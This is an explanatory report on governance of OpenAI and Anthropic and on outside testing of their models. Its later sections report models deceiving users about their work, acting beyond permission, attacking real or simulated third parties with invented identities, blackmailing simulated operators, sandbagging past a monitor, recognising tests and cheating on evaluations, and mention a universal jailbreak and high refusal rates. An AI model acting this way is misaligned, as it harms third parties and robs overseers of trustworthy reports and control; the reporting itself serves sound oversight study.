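A better-prepared board might have won. If it had published three documented examples on the Friday and briefed Microsoft beforehand, some employees would probably have hesitated to sign. The directors deserve much of the blame for losing, whether or not they were right about Altman. But the governance structure was meant for cases where the board disagreed with investors and staff about something valuable. In the first serious case, the investors and staff prevailed before anyone had investigated who was right.

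### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI then proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review in October 2024. She had standing because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit and state law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, who supervises charities that hold assets in that state, worked with her.

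San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports that a coalition of more than 60 Californian nonprofits wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity. In a letter to Attorney General Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI rejected a similar petition and accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions". By then it had conceded the main point by agreeing that the nonprofit would stay in control.

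The final plan removed the caps on profit and turned the for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside its commercial one. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the corporation, worth some $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft took about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

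The foundation's share has probably shrunk since then. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of that money bought new shares, the older shares make up 85.7% of the company (730/852), and the foundation's 26% of those is 22.3% of the whole company, worth about $190 billion. This estimate comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring.

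The foundation's control does not depend on that percentage, because it holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives its board the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and a power to remove them. The *Memorandum of Understanding* from the California Attorney General's Office (2025) sets out this arrangement and the other terms on which Bonta agreed not to object. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The corporation needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create other shares that vote on directors. It must also report publicly on its progress every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly.

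The foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a cut in its Class N rights. He did not obtain a veto, but the notice gives him time to investigate and perhaps go to court. The foundation's board may also choose to give up the Class N stock.

The larger weakness is that the foundation and the corporation have nearly the same directors. Of the foundation's ten directors in September 2026, nine also sat on the corporation's board, including Altman. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo's Quora, for example, is a major customer. The agreements required OpenAI to have a second director who serves only the foundation by late October 2026, but it had not named one by September. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia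 Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The old board had tried to do so in 2023 by firing Altman, but he returned within days, so the episode does little to weaken Weissman's point.

Some of the pressures of 2023 remain. Employees still own shares, and a planned stock-market listing will make them easier to sell. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, but Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. If a future board dismissed a popular chief executive, the staff and Microsoft would still have considerable leverage.

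### What the safety committee may halt

The strongest safeguard in the new structure is the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Jay Peters reported for The Verge that OpenAI made it a board oversight committee in September 2024, with authority to delay launches. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is the only foundation director who does not sit on the corporation's board. He may attend that board's meetings and receives the same information as its members. The other three committee members named in 2024, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, sit on both boards.

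The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power to halt applies to releases, but a model can help to train its successor without being released. The California memorandum also provides for the committee to have "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security in developing and deploying models. That right could cover training runs and internal deployment, but the contract that defines it is not public.

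The committee also depends on the company for its information and most of its help. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to support its oversight. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the corporation "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told reporters that the committee needed more independence to work well. The committee has still taken on more duties, including a role in disputes with embedded evaluators.

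### What it is known to have halted

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He recalled no pushback from the company. Lopatto and Field, covering the trial for The Verge, also reported the formal delays. This is the best evidence that the committee has real influence. But the published testimony does not include the models' names or the dates, so it does not establish that the committee delayed anything in 2026.

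OpenAI slowed down several times later that year, and presented each decision as its own. In early August it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It announced a wider pause on 18 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first model with critical cyber capabilities. It began releasing the model two days later.

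OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough, was supposed to specify safeguards for that level before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain found that the company had not updated the document since April 2025. The committee could still have objected, but it had no agreed written standard for judging the new safeguards.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing demanding tasks without help. It was also more deceptive with users about what it had and had not done, according to *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, an article on the Greek news site Reporter.gr that relayed the Wall Street Journal's report. The model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use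 outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision as a trade-off. A model that stays strictly within its permissions tends to give up when it hits an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up but worse at staying within its permissions. Neither Jain's statement nor the press reports attribute the decision to the committee. Managers may have consulted the committee, or its power to halt a release may have influenced them because they expected it to object, but there is no public evidence of either.

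The decision also applied only to release. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but that it sets "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. That suggests a lower bar for internal use.

### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk, an early donor, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves, and he asked for up to $134 billion. The case concerned OpenAI's whole turn towards profit, so it could have produced a ruling on how far a nonprofit may go in that direction.

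The case was decided on whether Musk had sued in time. OpenAI argued that he was too late, since his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, as the Daily Journal explains. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had missed the deadline, so it did not have to consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the claims, Michigan Public (2026) reports.

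Musk said he would appeal, but according to *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal summary on Mondaq, he had not done so by mid-August because the judge had not entered the separate final judgment he needed to appeal immediately. His antitrust claims were still before the court, which had also appointed a mediator.

The attorneys general are therefore the outsiders best placed to enforce the promises of 2025. Any dispute over the California memorandum goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta sued OpenAI there in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

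## Anthropic's trust and its safety policy

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, three years before its board dismissed Altman, and set up their own company in 2021. They later arranged for trustees with no financial stake in the company to choose most of its directors. They also promised to stop training more powerful models if the company's safety measures fell behind. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. The trustees kept their role when the company listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange that November.

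### How the trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's business arm. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees, and gave it a special class of stock, Class T. This stock has no economic value and no vote on ordinary stockholder business, but it lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this power grows as time passes and the company raises money. The trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust has the right to fill four.

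Trustees serve one-year terms. The existing trustees consult Anthropic when choosing new ones, so the company has some influence over who oversees it. The public has no say in the choice, just as it had none in the choice of OpenAI's directors.

The trust advises the board and management, and Anthropic must warn it before taking certain steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post based on the company's certificate of incorporation, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Once warned, the trustees could try to stop the step through the directors they elect. But Anthropic can use a model for its own research without transferring it to anyone, so the trustees may learn little about internal deployment from these warnings.

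Stockholders may be able to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Its original design included a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of them do so. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) gives 75% of voting power as one of two alternative thresholds that applied until November 2025, although the site's own check only partly confirmed the figure. loops found no such provision in the certificate in force in early October 2026. The certificate allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the trust's consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

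### The trustees and directors

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Anthropic has also announced the appointments of national security expert Richard Fontaine, legal scholar and former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke.

In early October 2026 the directors chosen by the trust were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. (loops inferred by elimination that the trust had chosen Liddell.) Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. Preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi, an investor.

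The seventh board seat belonged to the trust and had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. This left the trust's directors with three of six votes, and under the certificate the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust went at least four months without the board majority it was entitled to.

### An untested power

The trust has appointed directors, but there is no public record of it removing one, or of its directors outvoting the founders on a question of safety. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The post's main complaints were that the company had kept the terms private and that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust.

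Anthropic has described the trust as an experiment, and it presents the ability to change the arrangement as useful flexibility. Some way of amending it is reasonable, since trustees who choose their own successors could also go wrong, but that does not justify secrecy, because outsiders cannot judge how much flexibility there is without knowing who can use it. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Anthropic made its prospectus public four days later, with much more detail on the trust's voting rights.

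Anthropic's trust could influence management without publicly opposing it, because managers may drop plans they expect the trust to oppose, as with OpenAI's safety committee. But outsiders couldn't distinguish such a trust from one that never disagreed with management.

### A safety policy the company can rewrite

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's set of rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The first version, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels. If a model became able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have the safeguards for the corresponding level ready. Anthropic also committed to pause training or delay release if its models became too capable for its existing safeguards, until it had strengthened them.

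Anthropic could always change these rules. Under the policy before February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The trustees could object, but their consent was not required. The same two officials used written internal assessments to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and reported their decision to the board and the trust.

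The policy also required Anthropic to ask external experts for input on its assessments and to commission a review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its own procedures. Such a review can find a test that staff ran late or a report they failed to write. It isn't designed to assess whether the rules are strict enough, so Anthropic could relax a rule and still be found to comply with it.

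In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level of safeguards so that it no longer covered the most sophisticated insiders. There may have been good technical reasons for this, since stopping a determined employee with deep access is very hard. But Anthropic made the change about a week before it announced that Claude Opus 4 would have that level of safeguards, when it was about to have to meet the standard.

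### The end of the pledge to pause

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and went much further. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a February 2026 article by the news site Semafor, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company replaced the old pledge with Frontier Safety Roadmaps and risk reports. A roadmap lists non-binding safety goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. In a risk report, the company describes the dangers it sees in its models and argues that its safeguards are adequate. It plans to publish a risk report every three to six months and to have outside experts review it in some circumstances.

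Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that the science of testing was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the highest security requirements alone. Its main argument was that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

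Bostrom's example of the careful developer with a shrinking lead supports part of this, since a developer that promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do may lose the lead to one of them.

Critics answer that a pause matters most when competition is close, because companies are then most tempted to cut corners. The new policy gives Anthropic an excuse to continue in those conditions, and Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single event setting off an alarm. Outsiders could previously compare a model with a published threshold and argue that Anthropic had to stop, but now they can argue only that the company has missed a goal or reasoned badly.

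The critics are right that the public lost something when Anthropic dropped its pledge, although the pledge was worth less than it seemed if the company was prepared to drop it. Regular risk reports give outsiders more to examine. METR found the February report's argument on automated research inadequate, for example, but that finding didn't oblige Anthropic to do anything. The trust made no public statement when Anthropic dropped the pledge, so it is unclear whether the trustees agreed with the decision.

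### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of stock, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Buyers received Class A shares, which carry one vote each but can never produce a majority. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company was to issue a single Class F share, with 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, immediately before the offering closed. That share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders.

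Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can decide how it votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. This arrangement could last for decades. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, it begins to lapse only if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, and a 450-day transition then follows. If only three founders remained, two could decide how Founder LLC votes.

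The founders' vote doesn't cover the directors whom the trust elects. The prospectus says these directors will make up a majority of the board and that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove them. "Generally" may allow for an important exception. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly machine-edited version of a CTV News story, says the trust elects only three directors outright. It nominates a fourth, but the board's nominating committee, which the story says the founders are expected to control, must consent before that director can join or leave.

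The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) says only that the trust elects four of the seven directors. If the account in Head Topics is accurate, neither the trust nor the founders can install a majority against the other's wishes.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because a single body, the trust, can elect most of its board, and that the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The trust is meant to provide independence, but its power to elect directors has allowed an executive to help choose them. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell.

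The founders' new votes could also affect any surviving stockholder override of the trust. If the old 75% threshold applied to the new voting shares, for example, nobody could reach it without the founders, but the founders would need only about half of the remaining votes. The listing would then have made it harder for outside investors to override the trust and easier for the founders, whom the trust is supposed to oversee.

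### Duties to shareholders and the pressure of money

Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The structure protects directors who turn down a profitable release for safety reasons, but doesn't force them to do so.

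Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. They need 2% of a private company's shares, but once a company as large as Anthropic is listed, $2 million worth is enough. That was about 24,000 shares at the offering price of $83. The listing therefore made it much easier for an investor who cares about safety to sue, though an investor who cares only about profit can sue on the same terms. Winning would still be hard, because the law protects directors' informed and disinterested decisions unless no person of sound judgement would have approved them.

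Investors and suppliers can apply pressure without votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. Its cash at the end of September, plus the proceeds of the listing and a private share sale, comes to about $237 billion. That could cover the next year's bills during a long pause, but it is only about a quarter of the total commitments, so Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing.

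Dario Amodei said on the day of the listing that the extra money strengthened the company's resolve. He promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, and not to give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This promise went further than the safety policy, which makes an exception for close competition. Unlike his September pledge to admit outside evaluators, the promise gave nobody else a role in deciding how long is necessary.

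### Who can dismiss the chief executive

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the power to dismiss the chief executive belongs to the board. Anthropic's trust can't dismiss Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can replace the directors it chooses with people willing to do so, if it controls a fourth seat. The OpenAI Foundation can similarly replace the directors of OpenAI's business arm, but Altman and most of his fellow directors sit on both boards. Anthropic's trustees are further removed from the chief executive and have no money at stake, so they are better placed to act against him. They would still face the problem that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023, since Anthropic's employees also own shares and could threaten to leave. Amodei might also stay on the board after losing his job, because the founders' votes control the election of the directors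 the trust doesn't choose.

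## Testing models before release

Directors who want to stop a release need evidence about the model, and they may not want to rely on the managers who hope to release it. The oldest outside source of this evidence is an evaluator with temporary access to a nearly finished model. METR lists such tests going back to March 2023, when it examined GPT-4 and Claude in partnership with their developers. Government institutes now do similar work, and in 2025 two rival companies tested each other's models.

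### From agreement to published paragraph

Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage before the model's release in September 2026. Such tests begin with a contract. OpenAI described its usual terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), though they may have changed a little since. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offers all of them payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and says the payment never depends on the result.

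The contract excerpts also require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before they publish anything. The company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the excerpts class any output of an unreleased model or snapshot as confidential. Testers often work on a snapshot that the company never releases in exactly that form, so on a literal reading OpenAI could still stop them from publishing their results after the launch.

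According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had three days with a near-final version of the model. For two of those days, Apollo could run tests in bulk and read the model's chain of thought. It placed Astra in six simulated settings where the model had an opportunity to deceive someone. In one of them, a research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100.

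The public account of this test was two paragraphs in OpenAI's own document, published on the day of the launch. OpenAI did include Apollo's warning that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation about the safeguards, and the company's leadership judged them sufficient, a decision in which Apollo had no say.

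### What the government institutes can ask for

UK AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither has a statutory power to demand an unreleased model. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and later that year it and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI calls its work with the two companies "voluntary collaborations".

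The companies have voluntarily given testers substantial access. When UK AISI tested Astra, it could read the model's raw chain of thought and work without the cyber classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. But on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that ordinary users would receive were missing. UK AISI also ran out of time to test whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent.

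The institutes don't need permission to test a model whose developer has published its weights. UK AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models.

Government testers depend on politicians rather than on developers' fees. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) cites a report that the US Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, then reversed the decision during his onboarding.

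### The dispute over GPT-5.5

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to offer to the public. UK AISI gave both models a set of narrow cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

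The institute also used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. This difference is far too small to rank the two models.

Anthropic had dealt with the danger by restricting who could use its model. OpenAI instead relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round these safeguards, in six hours. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. UK AISI could not properly check that version.

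Shakeel Hashim objected in Transformer that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe, and that developers should not make such release decisions themselves. He accepted that the model might well be safe, partly because OpenAI also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts.

OpenAI's claims had slight outside support because outsiders took part in its red-teaming, but OpenAI ran those campaigns itself. The team that broke the safeguards was the obvious one to test the repair. That test would have taken a few more days and would not have changed who makes the final decision, so even someone who thinks companies should keep that decision can fault OpenAI for omitting it.

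### Attacks that nobody requested

UK AISI has also had trouble with its own tests. In July 2026 it ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident about an hour after discovering it.

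UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were allowed to do with it. The software developer Simon Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising, given that the institute had also switched off the models' cyber classifiers.

UK AISI later tested Astra's alignment in a simulation with no connection to real systems, where other language models generated the response to each of Astra's actions. Astra had to solve a hard cyber challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The institute wanted to know whether Astra would attack outside parties to get the answer.

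GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive the software's developers. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

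OpenAI's system card, published 25 days before UK AISI's post, gives a lower figure of 60 runs in 499, or 12%. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the two figures may come from different runs or different ways of counting. The card also reports that the figure fell to 2 in 500, or 0.4%, when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. At that rate, a company that ran 1,000 such tasks would still expect about four attacks.

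In OpenAI's own tests, Astra had behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had planted a weak point near some very hard cyber problems to see whether a model would cheat by attacking it. Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. On launch day, OpenAI summarised such results by calling Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". Its launch-day account of UK AISI's external test gave no figure for Sol, so readers learned only later that Astra had behaved worse than Sol in that test.

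Both results can be correct. A model may learn to leave a planted weakness alone and still attack someone else's software. OpenAI warns in the same document that a score of zero on its test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. Still, a developer is likely to test for the failures it has just trained against, so a second team using different scenarios can find failures the developer missed.

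### When a model recognises the test

Astra often considered whether UK AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes its targets are simulated, the 29.2% figure is much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. But other developers' models have attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated, so a model that justifies attacks this way is safe only if it is never mistaken.

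Testing agents on the live internet gives more realistic results than testing them in a simulation, but the agents may hurt someone, as they did in July. A simulation avoids that risk, but the model may detect that it is in one.

Recent models detect that they are being evaluated more often, or at least mention it more often. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo could not compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to that model's chain of thought.

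How often models show awareness of being tested depends heavily on how artificial the test is. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had the new models redo the final step. Astra showed this awareness in 9.6% of the replays and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% for the earlier models in the original work.

OpenAI also checked whether Astra's good results came from recognising that it was being tested. Across all the replays, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57%, so Astra's improvement doesn't seem to come merely from behaving better when it recognised a test.

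However, this check can detect a model's awareness of being tested only if the model writes it down. UK AISI estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol, though it cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. When instructed to reason in a particular style, Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. A model with these skills could recognise a test without revealing this in its written reasoning.

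A model could also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. OpenAI instructed two models, Sol and Astra, to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught almost every case with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. Astra was following instructions, and there is no evidence that it sandbags of its own accord. But OpenAI concedes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

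Better-disguised tests would help, but they are hard to build. In April 2026 UK AISI described putting an agent in a sealed environment on its research platform and asking what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

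### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's released models, and they published the results that August. Each used the other's ordinary developer interface, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, and neither shared its weights or training records.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, largely by having an AI auditor hold long simulated conversations with them. It looked for flattery, help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine oversight. In these tests, o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help simulated users with seriously harmful projects. Every model tested from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator when it had a strong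 incentive and an easy opportunity.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions meant to provoke invented answers, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models refused far less and made more things up. Neither approach is simply better, and each company could see from the other's results that its own approach was a choice.

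A rival AI company has advantages that most outside testers lack. It trains similar models by similar methods, so it knows which failures to expect, and it has the resources to run thousands of test conversations. It also has test scenarios that the other company's staff have never seen and so can't have trained the model against, even by accident.

A company testing a rival's models also has reasons to exaggerate problems or understate them. Understating them avoids provoking a harsh reply and makes both companies look responsible. In this case, each company published findings that embarrassed both, which is mildly reassuring. However, Anthropic had developed many of its test scenarios on Claude, so the comparison may have been unfair in ways that neither company could measure.

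Commercial rivalry also restricts access. Shortly before the reports appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general use of Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, but promised to keep access open for safety testing. A company will be even more reluctant to show a competitor an unreleased model, so such exchanges are better suited to testing released models. By the time the companies published their reports, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which neither report covered.

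The companies described the exercise as a pilot and do not seem to have repeated it. UK AISI and Apollo, not Anthropic, ran the outside alignment tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card.

### How cheating changed METR's result

Testers can have good access to a model and still be unable to say what they measured. On 26 June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that it had carried out in partnership with OpenAI. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

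To find it, METR gives the model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the time horizon, the curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks by exploiting the test to get a passing score instead of doing the work. Its time horizon is about 11.3 hours if these runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

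The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one, or more than four and a half doublings. If time horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimates, changing how cheating is counted shifts the estimate by as much as about a year and a half of progress would.

The gap can be this large because the curve is fairly flat. If β were 0.6, for example, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would succeed at 45% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 270 hours would succeed at 84%. METR has few tasks that long, so reclassifying a modest number of runs can change the estimated horizon greatly. The 270-hour figure is also an extrapolation far beyond the longest task the model attempted.

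The 11.3-hour figure may be too low, because the model might have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. The 270-hour figure is surely too high as a measure of useful ability, because finding a flaw in the scoring isn't the same as completing almost seven 40-hour weeks of work. METR did not treat either figure as robust. A government that had set a limit of, say, 100 hours could not have told from these results whether Sol exceeded it.

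METR could see the problem because it examined how the model got its scores. An evaluator who received only a table of passes and failures would have confidently reported a single score. The problem is unlikely to be limited to one model or laboratory, since UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Late tests and short windows

UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern defences and no planted route for an attacker. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

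The test conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems sooner than UK AISI intended. No security team was watching, and one of the standard Windows protections was off. So the result doesn't show that the models could break into any well-defended company. UK AISI still regards it as a minimum measure of their abilities, because better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could make them more effective.

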